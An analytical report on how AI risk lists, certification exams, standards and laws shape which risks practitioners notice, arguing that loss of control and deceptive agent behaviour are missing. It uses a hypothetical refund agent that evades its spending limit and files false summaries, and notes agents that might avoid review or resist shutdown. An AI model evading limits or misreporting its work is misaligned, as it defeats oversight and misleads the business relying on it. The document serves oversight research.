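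Exams need questions with settled answers, which may help explain why the IAPP dropped its domain on open debates. That need can't explain the gaps in the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, because neither was written as an exam. An examiner could still describe an agent that gets around its spending limit and ask candidates what the company should check first. That question has a defensible answer whatever one thinks about the future of AI.

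Job surveys are a more plausible explanation for what the exams cover. The first AIGP syllabus, which IAPP volunteers and experts wrote quickly, covered some safety research, and the later, more practical versions cover less. This is roughly what one would expect if exam boards increasingly followed people's daily work. A stronger test would need the survey results. If a panel had listed "compare an agent's reports with its logs" and respondents had rated it unimportant, the survey would clearly be responsible for the task's absence from the exam. If the panel had never listed it, the problem would be the choice of experts.

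Existing law explains the exams' priorities well. Privacy and discrimination have been legal problems for decades, and law takes up a large part of the AIGP exam, though NIST named confabulation and exam boards covered unreliable models without needing a law to prompt them. Laws and codes for developers now cover loss of control. So far, the AIGP has added the EU AI Act but has not named that risk. If the IAPP adds it after further laws take effect, that would suggest its syllabus follows legislation with a delay.

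### Commercial interest

An expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO texts as recommendations, because requirements are expensive. This could help explain why human oversight appears in ISO/IEC 42001 only as guidance.

Industry self-interest is less convincing as a reason for leaving a risk out altogether. Discrimination and privacy violations cost companies a great deal in fines and lawsuits, yet every document in the comparison includes them. Some of the largest AI developers also discuss loss of control in public, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to hide the subject from practitioners.

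Companies can shape a list without trying to keep any risk off it. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so those who already have a policy can frame the draft. A company's internal policy mostly covers problems the company already manages. If several companies submit such policies, the first draft will cover data quality well but have little on agents that misreport their work.

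The best evidence would be the companies' own comments. Researchers could read the responses to NIST's drafts and look for requests to delete mentions of deceptive behaviour or misaligned goals. They can't do the same for SC 42 or JTC 21 while those committees' minutes stay private.

### What happens when safety researchers take part?

The groups that the European Commission names as participants in JTC 21 represent consumers, workers, small businesses, environmental groups and equality bodies, or work on children's rights and the auditing of algorithms. Few of them work on loss of control. The Commission's list is incomplete, so safety researchers may also be taking part, but it is consistent with the results of the European debate so far, in which fundamental rights have had effective advocates.

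The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had different drafters, and it requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of loss of control. Its chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about that risk. Industry was heavily involved here too, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. A strong industry presence therefore does not always keep loss of control out of the final text.

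The comparison is flawed, however, because the AI Act required the code to deal with systemic risks from the most capable models. Any group of drafters would have had to consider severe harm. A fairer test would be a general standard for high-risk AI, written by a committee that included several safety researchers.

Safety organisations have had less success when they could only comment. Several of MIRI's smaller proposals to NIST have close counterparts in the final profile, but the category it proposed does not. Commenting seems to be a good way to improve the actions for a risk already on the list, but a poor way to get a new risk added. The Berkeley researchers instead wrote their own version of the framework, which leaves NIST's official list unchanged.

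NIST's revision of its main framework should help settle some of this. In 2023 and 2024, its staff could reasonably call the evidence on loss of control thin, but that is harder after the 2026 guidance on control incidents. If the revised framework still doesn't mention the risk, NIST's choice of readers or instructions from the White House will look like a more likely explanation than a lack of evidence.

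## How do the lists reach the workplace?

The lists reach the workplace mostly through exams, courses and the people who take them. Exam boards include the NIST framework and ISO standards in their syllabuses, training firms build courses around those syllabuses, and people who pass the exams write policies and train their colleagues. Customers, auditors, software companies and a Texas law give organisations more reasons to use the same documents. The links between the texts are easy to show, but there is much less evidence on how many employers ask for the certificates. The exams are also less specific about risks than the lists are. They cover confabulation as a general concern about accuracy and do not mention loss of control by name.

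### The crosswalk between NIST and ISO

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document with the parts of another. NIST hosts one for its main framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already follows the framework can use the crosswalk to estimate how much of the standard it has covered, which makes adopting both less work.

These rows are the most relevant to the missing risks:

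| NIST subcategory | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| AI risk training for staff and partners (GOVERN 2.2) | Competence |
| Safe decommissioning (GOVERN 1.7) | Operation and monitoring |
| Human oversight (MAP 3.5) | Responsible design and development, technical documents, information for users |
| Unanticipated and emergent risks (MEASURE 3.1) | The management system, risk assessment, impact assessment |
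| Risks that are hard to measure (MEASURE 3.2) | Event logs, operation and monitoring, continual improvement |

Some of these matches are loose. The row on decommissioning matches taking a system out of service safely with monitoring it while it runs. These are different tasks, but a busy team could read the row and conclude that it had done both. The table also contains slips, such as using the code B.2.2 for "AI policy" in several rows and for "Customers" in another.

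The crosswalk from NIST to ISO covers NIST's main framework but not its Generative AI Profile. A company that uses it to move to ISO therefore keeps NIST's process without the twelve risks listed in the profile, including the entries on weapons and confabulation.

The AIGP exam connects to both documents through its current syllabus, which includes the NIST framework and ISO standards 22989 (on AI terms and concepts), 42001 and 42005, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained* (2026), a guide from Training Camp, which sells exam courses. The outline for ISACA's AI risk exam names no particular framework, so instructors have more choice, although NIST's and ISO's are the obvious ones to teach.

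### From the syllabus to the classroom

IAPP advises AIGP candidates to start with the body of knowledge, then take a preparation class, then try a 100-question practice exam. DataGrail's *The Essential AIGP Certification Study Guide for Privacy Teams* recommends matching every sub-topic in the syllabus to a piece of study material, so that candidates don't miss any. This is good exam technique, but it means that a risk without a sub-topic gets no study time unless a teacher adds it.

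Teachers have little room to go beyond the syllabus. Training Camp's two-day AIGP boot camp covers all four domains and includes practice on scenario questions. An instructor who spent an hour on AI agents that evade their limits would have to cut something that is definitely on the syllabus.

Courses can also give NIST and ISO more weight than the exam does. Training Camp's *How AIGP Maps to the EU AI Act* tells candidates that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act appear in every domain. This is partly right, because ideas from the NIST and ISO documents, such as impact assessments, come up throughout the exam, but the syllabus names those documents only in its part on standards and tools. The more a course relies on them, the more it will miss what they leave out.

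Changes to a syllabus spread quickly. When the IAPP released version 2.1 of its syllabus, the seller of Udemy's online course *AI Governance Professional AIGP 2025* announced it as a "BREAKING UPDATE" before the new exam came into use. The announcement listed two changes, including the addition of AI agents. This is encouraging for anyone who wants practitioners to learn about loss of control. If the IAPP added that topic, course sellers would probably be teaching it within months, without anyone having to persuade them individually.

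### From the certificate to the office

The evidence is weakest on employers. Training Camp suggests six kinds of job for AIGP holders, from compliance officer to AI risk manager. It also cites IAPP research from 2026 in which only 1.5 per cent of organisations were fully satisfied with their AI governance staffing. That suggests employers want something they don't have, but it may be more staff or people who can test a model, not necessarily AIGP holders.

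Neither Training Camp's guide nor the IAPP's study guide gives the number of people who hold the AIGP or the share of AI governance job advertisements that ask for it. Both figures would make it much easier to judge how far the syllabus reaches the workplace. It would also help to know whether employers require the certificate or only list it as an advantage, since a requirement gives applicants a much stronger reason to study the syllabus.

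The US Defense Department, a very large employer, doesn't ask for these certificates in its cyber jobs. According to Training Camp, the department's September 2025 list of qualifications that count towards those jobs doesn't include the AIGP or ISACA's AAISM or AAIA.

The duties expected of certificate holders once they have the job are clearer. The AIGP syllabus includes training and awareness for an organisation's staff. ISACA expects people with its AI risk credential to help build AI risk into "enterprise-wide awareness training". It also expects them to be able to write AI risk policies, add AI to existing risk registers and advise on contracts with suppliers. One certificate holder could therefore influence how everyone in a company thinks about AI risk, even if no one else there has seen the syllabus.

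ISO/IEC 42001 gives certified companies another reason to run such training. People whose work affects the company's AI performance must be competent, and the company must keep evidence of this. A personal credential is convenient evidence to show an auditor. Staff must also be aware of the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system and what happens if they don't follow it. These awareness requirements don't name any particular risk, so what staff learn depends largely on what whoever wrote the policy knew.

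At the clothes shop, for example, a sales assistant might watch a 20-minute presentation by the compliance officer, who based it on her boot camp. The boot camp's instructor worked from the IAPP's syllabus, which drew on NIST. At each step, someone had to shorten the material, so the sales assistant may hear little more than "check the AI's answers and watch out for bias". That advice is sensible, but it won't lead anyone to compare the refund agent's summaries with the bank's records.

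### What Texas and Colorado reward

A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 gives companies a legal reason to follow the Generative AI Profile. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) allows a company that breaks its rules on AI to escape liability if the company finds the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk also qualifies. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company would have a good argument that it is one of these frameworks.

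The reward for following NIST is narrow. A company that follows it has a defence only if it has also discovered the problem. It can get the same protection without NIST if it learns of the violation from its own testing or from a user's complaint. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Most of the law's prohibitions on businesses depend on intent, such as using AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Few respectable companies expect to need a defence against that, even with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

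An AI refund agent that evades its spending limit breaks none of these rules. Texas therefore rewards companies for using NIST's list but doesn't regulate most of the risks on it.

Texas companies would have a legal reason to consider loss of control if NIST added it to the profile, without another vote by the legislature, because the law refers to the "most recent version". NIST could also remove misinformation from the profile, as the White House has told it to do with the main framework. Companies could then ignore that risk and still comply with the latest profile.

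Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, went further. It required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people, and they could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative to NIST under the same act. The act gave lawyers and consultants an easy argument for recommending both documents.

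That argument is now out of date. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that drops the duties to manage risk and assess impacts. Companies must instead tell consumers when AI materially influences an important decision and explain decisions that go against them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law also replaces the old legal defence with a 60-day period to fix violations, according to Byte Back (2026). *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) does not mention NIST or ISO. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

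One requirement in the new law is more useful against deceptive behaviour than most of the lists. Consumers can ask for a human review of a decision that went against them, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. For example, an employer's reviewer would have to read a rejected candidate's application, not just the system's score. Checking the evidence this way would also expose a false report by an AI system, even if the reviewer had never heard of deceptive behaviour. But the law covers only decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, so it doesn't help the clothes shop.

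### Certificates in place of questionnaires

Large companies often send a new supplier a long questionnaire on security, privacy and now AI. Answering a different one for every customer is tedious, so suppliers would rather show a certificate.

The Malaysian technology company Aventra Group announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in October in a press release, *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), and promised that customers could now "entirely bypass" reviews that take months. Taking this literally would be a mistake, because the audit examined how Aventra manages AI and did not test a particular product. Still, a tired procurement team will find the offer attractive. If the team accepts, the contents of the standard matter more because nobody asks further questions.

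Few organisations can make this offer so far. Aventra says it is one of fewer than 400 certificate holders worldwide, and NovelVista, a training company, reports an estimate of about 350 by the middle of 2026. Both figures are rough and come from companies with something to sell, and Aventra benefits from being seen as one of only a few holders. A better count should now be possible, because the ISO Survey, an annual tally of certificates from accredited bodies, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The same survey counted 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. If the figure of 400 is about right, there are roughly 4,000 ISO 9001 certificates for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

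The standard's direct reach is small, but its indirect reach is probably much larger, because certificate holders include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, whose customers may well accept the certificate without asking further questions. Far more people will also encounter the standard through an exam or software than through an audit.

### Compliance software

Compliance software typically turns each requirement into a field with an owner, a status and a place to upload evidence. The wording often comes from a catalogue that combines many standards. For example, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches each clause of ISO/IEC 42001 with controls from a general catalogue for security and compliance teams.

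ISO sells its text, so the catalogue replaces the wording of each clause with a notice to buy a licensed copy. Next to the notice is a control written for the catalogue, sometimes in language taken from NIST. The control beside clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation, covers recording an AI system's intended purposes, beneficial uses, relevant laws, norms and the settings where people will use it. This is almost exactly the list in NIST's MAP 1.1. A user who has never bought the standard might mistake NIST's advice for ISO's requirement.

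In a note, the catalogue's compilers dismiss the standard's sentence on climate change as a political addition that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. They still matched the clause with a control on environmental impact, so the note may do little harm. But someone working between the committee and the workplace could weaken a requirement that national delegations spent years negotiating.

Companies also assess their suppliers with ready-made lists. Black Kite's *BK-GA³™ AI Assessment Framework* has numbered items, each tagged with the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Its categories include non-discrimination, privacy, explainability, testing, and staff training. The first item covers whether the organisation has a board-approved AI governance framework. A supplier can answer that truthfully in a minute and attach the document, but finding out whether its AI agent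 reports its own work accurately takes much longer, and the supplier may have no document that shows it.

### Following two risks along the chain

Confabulation is a good test of how well the chain works, because NIST defines it clearly and suggests practical checks. Loss of control has no entry in NIST's profile, so its best starting point is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The table has the closest topic to each risk at several points:

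| Document | Confabulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | An entry of its own, with suggested checks | No entry |
| Texas law | Included, because the law refers to the whole profile | Not mentioned |
| AIGP syllabus | Testing and monitoring performance | Deactivating a model; the EU AI Act, which leads to the code |
| AAIR outline | Testing and validation | Human oversight at critical decision points |
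| Secure Controls Framework | Deciding whether a system achieves its purpose | Feedback on "unanticipated impacts" |
| Black Kite | Testing, validation and evaluation | Monitoring, auditing and logging |

The word "confabulation" has not spread widely. The AIGP syllabus leaves out the profile, and ISACA's outline contains neither "confabulation" nor the more common "hallucination". A supplier assessment includes the risk within a broad category on testing.

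The risk of wrong answers still reaches the workplace. Anyone who sees a field called "testing" will think of it, because testing has always meant checking whether a product works. Practitioners also don't depend on the lists to learn about this risk, since most people who have used a chatbot for a few weeks have caught it making something up.

The EU's code names loss of control, but the AIGP syllabus, which covers the EU AI Act and not the code, does not. Only related measures reach the workplace: a policy for switching a model off, a person who approves decisions, and logs. These are worth having, but an employee who sees a field called "human oversight" will probably enter the reviewer's name without asking whether the agent could avoid the review.

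The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on control incidents is a second possible starting point. It came out in October 2026, too late for any of the exams compared here. The next revisions of the AIGP and AAIR will be an early sign of whether exam boards will cover it or treat it as a matter for developers.

### Why organisations end up with the same list

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered an influential explanation of this kind of spread in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), where they asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or publishers, become so alike. They argued that organisations often copy a practice because it makes them look legitimate, whether or not it makes them work better. They described three pressures that make organisations more alike.

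Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. In the United States, legal pressure to use AI risk lists is currently weak, since Colorado has dropped its reference to NIST and the Texas defence is narrow. Pressure from customers is probably stronger, because a small supplier can't easily refuse a questionnaire from its biggest client.

Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy successful organisations when nobody is sure what to do. Companies face this uncertainty in AI governance because they can't easily tell whether their programmes have prevented any harm. Aventra's press release is a good example, since the company advertises whom it resembles with a headline that begins "Among the Giants".

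Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take the same courses, read the same material and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would become more alike the more they relied on credentials when hiring. A hospital, an insurer and a clothes shop with AIGP holders on their staff would then have similar AI risk registers, even though their AI systems are very different. Any risk missing from the syllabus would tend to be missing from all three registers.

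Researchers could test this theory by collecting risk registers from companies with and without certificate holders. If a shop's register described agents that make payments and a hospital's described faulty summaries, people would be drawing the risks from their own systems, and the theory would explain less. If both registers had the same eight headings in the same order, the theory would have strong support.

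The theory also gives some grounds for optimism, because the pressures that spread a gap can spread a correction just as well. If the IAPP and a few admired companies started naming loss of control as a risk, many others would follow even if the arguments hadn't convinced them.

### How compliance practice can change the law

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman examines what happens after a vague law passes. Her main example is the US ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress did not explain what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another. Over the following decades, judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, so employers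 in effect helped decide what the law required of them.

The AI laws contain similarly open phrases. Colorado's 2024 act required "reasonable care", and Texas requires a company to comply "substantially" with a framework that NIST never designed as a checklist. Compliance officers, consultants and software companies will be the first to decide what these phrases mean in practice. If Edelman's account is right, they will settle on things that are easy to document, such as a committee, a policy and a completed register, and courts will later accept these as enough. The legal standard would then leave out any risk missing from the usual register.

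It is too early to know whether this will happen in Texas, where the law is less than a year old. Elsewhere, authorities have sometimes deferred to what companies already do, but not always. Colorado's old act is a fairly direct example of legislators adopting an existing compliance framework as their measure of care, but they have since abandoned it. The European Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the EU AI Act.

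Edelman's work also gives reason to doubt that adding a line to the list would solve the problem. DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that a new category would spread, but much of what spreads could be paperwork. The shop's compliance software might gain a field for whether staff can shut down the agent, and someone could tick "yes" and attach the policy without ever testing a shutdown.

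## Does training change which risks practitioners notice?

Training probably helps people notice the risks it covers, but no study appears to have tested this on holders of the AIGP, an ISACA credential or any similar certificate. There is even less evidence that leaving a risk out of a course makes people worse at noticing it. In surveys, practitioners mostly worry about misinformation, privacy, security and inaccurate output. These worries only partly match the syllabuses, so practitioners must also learn about risks elsewhere, such as from the news and their own work.

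### The nearest evidence

Nobody seems to have compared the risks noticed by certified and uncertified staff, or tested the same staff before and after an exam course. The closest studies are about other kinds of teaching, or about giving people better information on risk.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a tool that finds past AI incidents relevant to a new product. They asked 21 people familiar with AI to draw a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then use the tool and revise the diagram. Participants generally agreed that they had considered a wider range of risks by the end. One said, "Initially I just wrote bias, misinformation, and job displacement". But the study had no control group, and people asked to revise a plan will usually find something to add.

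In *RiskRAG* (2025), 38 AI developers and 40 designers named significantly more risks when they had a more detailed risk report on an AI model. This is good evidence that a list of risks helps people while they are using it, but weaker evidence about what they remember from a course they took last year.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course that kept returning to hallucinations. Students' average confidence in detecting them rose from 2.88 to 4.08, the largest gain among eight confidence ratings. This fits the idea that people learn what their teachers emphasise, but the students were rating themselves, and confidence can be a poor guide to skill. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) covers a class exercise on whether to trust add-ons for AI agents. Beforehand, students rated themselves most confident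 about making that decision, which didn't mean they were well prepared for it. Afterwards, six of them were more specific about what to check. They already had suitable habits from reviewing ordinary software and had to learn to apply them to agents, which is encouraging for auditors.

People can also say they are more aware of risks without judging specific cases any differently. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students, and those in computing and data science reported more awareness of AI risk than the others. But when the students rated specific scenarios, such as a security flaw or a privacy problem, the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

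*Think First, Verify Always* (2025) has a stronger design because it includes a comparison group. People who had brief training in AI risks did better than that group on questions about realistic scenarios, with a difference of 44 per cent on ethical responsibility. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately after the training, not their behaviour at work months later.

These studies give some support to the idea that people notice a risk more readily after someone points it out. They don't test what happens to risks that nobody mentions.

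### A study that would settle it

Comparing people or companies that have certificates with those that don't can mislead, because the two groups may already have differed. TrustArc's *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026) found that organisations whose privacy programmes follow recognised frameworks score about 20 points above the average on its privacy index. But a company that cares about privacy is more likely to adopt a framework, so the framework may explain little of the difference. Likewise, people who choose to take the AIGP may already be unusually curious about AI risk.

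Random assignment would solve this problem. Researchers could recruit 900 people who want to take an AIGP course and randomly divide them into three groups. One would take the course now, another would take it with an extra hour on loss of control and deceptive model behaviour, and the third would wait six months.

Everyone would then get the same case file, containing a refund agent's daily summaries, its logs, the shop's bank records and some customer complaints. The researchers would plant several problems in the file, including biased refusals, a privacy leak and false summaries. They would ask only "What would you look into?", because a list of options would reveal the answers. Graders who didn't know which group each person was in would mark the replies. The researchers would repeat the test with a new file before the waiting group started its course.

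The interesting comparison is between the ordinary course and no course:

| Result for people who took the ordinary course | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They find more bias and privacy problems, and just as many false summaries | The course teaches its own topics and does no harm elsewhere |
| They find more bias and privacy problems, but fewer false summaries | The course narrows their attention |
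| They find more problems of every kind | The course teaches general habits of checking |
| They find no more than the waiting group | The course changes what people know, but not what they notice |

The study would need about 300 people per group. If 20 per cent of the waiting group noticed the false summaries, researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent. A professional association could run the study fairly cheaply because it already has the candidates and the courses.

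### What practitioners say they worry about

ISACA polls people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy every year. More than 3,400 answered in 2026, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The table compares their most-cited AI risks with the 2025 results from ISACA:

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Place in the practitioners' documents |
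|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 80% | 82% | One of NIST's twelve risks |
| Privacy violations | 69% | 74% | Named in all five documents compared earlier |
| Social engineering | 63% | 60% | Part of CompTIA's security exam |
| Loss of intellectual property | 53% | 58% | Named by NIST, ISACA and CompTIA |
| Job displacement | 40% | 42% | Not one of NIST's twelve risks |

Discrimination is missing from this list even though all five documents name it, which suggests that syllabuses don't control what people worry about. Job displacement is on the list, but probably wouldn't be if they did. It gets plenty of news coverage, which may explain its place better than any course does.

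The share of respondents whose organisations train all employees on AI rose from 22 to 33 per cent between the two polls, yet the five risks stayed in the same order. This is only weak evidence that training makes little difference, because different people may have answered each year and much of the training was probably about how to use AI.

The IAPP asks more broadly about risks to the governance of digital technologies. Jones and Saniuk-Heinig (2025), in *Navigate*, report that more than 600 people answered between April and June 2025. Privacy came first with 58 per cent, according to the full ranking in IAPP's *Navigate* (2025). IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) reports that a year later nearly 600 people chose their top three from 22 risks, and privacy was not in the published top ten. The leading answer was that politicians were giving governance and compliance a lower priority. The percentages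 from the two years aren't comparable, and the options may have changed. Still, people with years of privacy training put political risk at the top, so training isn't the only influence on their answers.

Neither IAPP ranking lists loss of control or deceptive behaviour. The second item in both is "AI technologies as accelerating or compounding the risk of adverse outcomes", which is vague enough to include almost any risk.

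For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about which AI risks their organisations were working to reduce (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The options included inaccuracy, privacy, explainability, fairness, two kinds of cyberattack and "unauthorized or unintended action". The last of these is closer to loss of control than anything in the AIGP or ISACA outlines, but there was no option for deceptive behaviour. A company that had caught its AI agent filing false reports would have had to choose another category, perhaps inaccuracy. Surveys with fixed options therefore can't show whether practitioners notice risks missing from the list.

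*State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a separate McKinsey survey of about 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. In it, 74 per cent of respondents rated inaccuracy as highly relevant and 72 per cent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly 60 per cent called gaps in knowledge and training the main barrier to responsible AI, but their opinion doesn't establish that current courses would fill those gaps. When the IAPP asked about obstacles in spring 2024, 49 per cent of its respondents chose a lack of understanding of AI, but only 13 per cent chose a lack of professional training or certification, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025).

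### Can they switch it off?

Between 6 and 22 February, ISACA's 2026 poll asked 681 European professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Fifty-nine per cent didn't know, and another 21 per cent said it would take half an hour or less (ISACA (2026)). Because the question was about speed, the 59 per cent figure doesn't mean that most European organisations doubt they could shut down an AI system.

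An auditor who doesn't run the system could reasonably answer "don't know" even if her colleagues in IT could stop it in a minute. The worldwide figure was similar, at 56 per cent, and only 7 per cent said that a halt would take more than an hour (ISACA, 2026). More worryingly, 39 per cent of respondents in the full poll didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Someone responsible for AI risk should be able to find that out before an incident. The question about speed also assumes that the system will stop when told to.

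ISACA could easily report this poll's answers separately for people with its AI audit and security credentials. If they were no more likely to know about a shutdown process than colleagues in similar jobs, it would be hard to argue that the credentials had changed what they look for. If they were more likely to know, the result would be harder to interpret, because organisations that pay for credentials may also be better prepared.

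### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He found that 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

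People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI risks. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity alone accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

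Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry could easily come first. A small group may also account for much of the link between knowing the research and worrying about AI. About 9 per cent of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, and they naturally knew the terms and took the risks seriously. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

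Field also ran a small experiment within his survey, randomly assigning each person one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he found no clear effect. Because 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per reading, he could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also much less than a course. Still, this is the only part of the survey that tests cause and effect, and it doesn't support the idea that a little exposure makes people more concerned.

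These findings are weak evidence about compliance officers. Field's respondents can judge a safety argument against their own knowledge of how models work, whereas a privacy lawyer may depend much more on what her course taught. Someone can also worry a great deal about human extinction and never compare an agent's reports with the bank's records, so concern about AI risk doesn't show that a person will notice it.

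### How professionals learn to see

In *Professional Vision* (1994), the anthropologist Charles Goodwin describes in detail how training changes perception. In one of his cases, students at an archaeological field school learn to record the colour of soil. They put a little damp earth on a trowel, hold it behind the holes in a standard colour chart and write down the code of the closest match. Because their form has a space for colour and a teacher has shown them how to fill it in, the students see a difference between two browns where a passer-by would see brown dirt.

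An AI risk register might work similarly. If it has a row for bias, staff will compare error rates between groups of customers and can find differences that nobody would see by reading one decision at a time. Goodwin shows convincingly how people acquire this kind of skill, but he doesn't measure how much they miss when the form has no space for something.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of how categories affect organisations, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe how nursing researchers in Iowa drew up a standard list of what nurses do. The researchers did this partly because hospitals tended to treat nursing as part of the price of a room. The list included using humour to help patients. Once a task had a name and a code, a hospital could count it, study it and put it in a budget. The researchers also worried about listing too much, since managers could use a very detailed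 list to watch nurses more closely.

Nurses were cheering up patients long before anyone gave the work a code. Without a code, administrators couldn't see the work, though the nurses knew they were doing it. The same may be true of AI risks. An employee at the clothes shop could notice that the refund agent's summaries are false, find no suitable field in the compliance software and mention it to a colleague instead. The shop's records would then be the same as if she had noticed nothing. So if a risk is missing from a company's register, that is poor evidence that its staff haven't noticed it, although the result for the company may be much the same.

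### Value-at-risk before 2008

Banking is a well-documented case of a whole profession relying on one measure of risk. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. A bank with a one-day 99 per cent VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more, so the loss on such a day could be $60 million or $5 billion.

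J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating value at risk (VaR) in 1994, and from 1996 international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Financial risk managers studied VaR for GARP's main exam. By the mid-2000s, a risk manager could move from one large bank to another and find much the same measure in the daily report.

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on the American housing market in 2007. In its report to shareholders the next year, UBS attributed much of the loss to mortgage securities with the highest credit rating. Its value-at-risk (VaR) model used five years of price data for securities with that rating, and prices had been stable throughout. The bank's enormous position in these securities therefore added very little to its VaR and looked safe.

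This fits the idea that a shared tool can produce a shared blind spot, but other facts count against a simple version of it. Goldman Sachs also used VaR, but its managers looked at daily profits and losses too. In December 2006 they noticed that the mortgage desk had lost money for days in a row, held a meeting and cut back. Banking supervisors who compared large firms in 2008 found that those which used several measures and questioned their assumptions had generally done better.

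Since the 1990s, critics had argued about how poorly VaR handles rare, extreme losses, and textbooks explained this weakness, so ignorance was not the main problem either. But positions with a low VaR needed less capital, and traders earned bonuses on the profits, so few people at a bank had much reason to raise the issue forcefully. No one can say how much of the damage came from what risk managers had learned and how much from what their employers rewarded.

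The precedent is therefore moderate evidence that a standard tool can draw attention away from a risk, but weak evidence that training was the cause, because nobody compared risk managers who had passed an exam with those who hadn't. The official correction did not come until 2016, when the international committee that writes the rules replaced VaR for this purpose with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

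### What else could cause a shared blind spot?

Practitioners might overlook the same risks without any training, partly because of the jobs they already hold. According to the IAPP's profession report, organisations typically put half of their AI governance staff in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. A privacy lawyer will look for privacy problems first whether or not she takes the AIGP, and her employer probably chose the AIGP because it suits privacy lawyers. In the IAPP analysis *Whose risk is it anyway?*, Saniuk-Heinig found that people in different sectors and roles share many digital risks but describe and rank them differently. If jobs matter more than training, an auditor and a lawyer with the same certificate should still notice different things in the refund agent's file.

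Employers also influence which risks people follow up. In almost every risk category in McKinsey's survey on trust, fewer organisations were working on the risk than considered it relevant. So people often know about a problem that their company does little about. At the clothes shop, managers want complaints settled within an hour. If an employee asks to pause the agent while she checks its summaries, complaints will take longer to settle, and that may discourage her from asking again.

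Existing law helps explain what the exams cover, but it explains ISACA's poll results less well, because misinformation tops the poll's list and few companies have a legal duty to prevent it. McKinsey also found that some regulations influenced companies' AI practices less than before, while its average score for those practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3.

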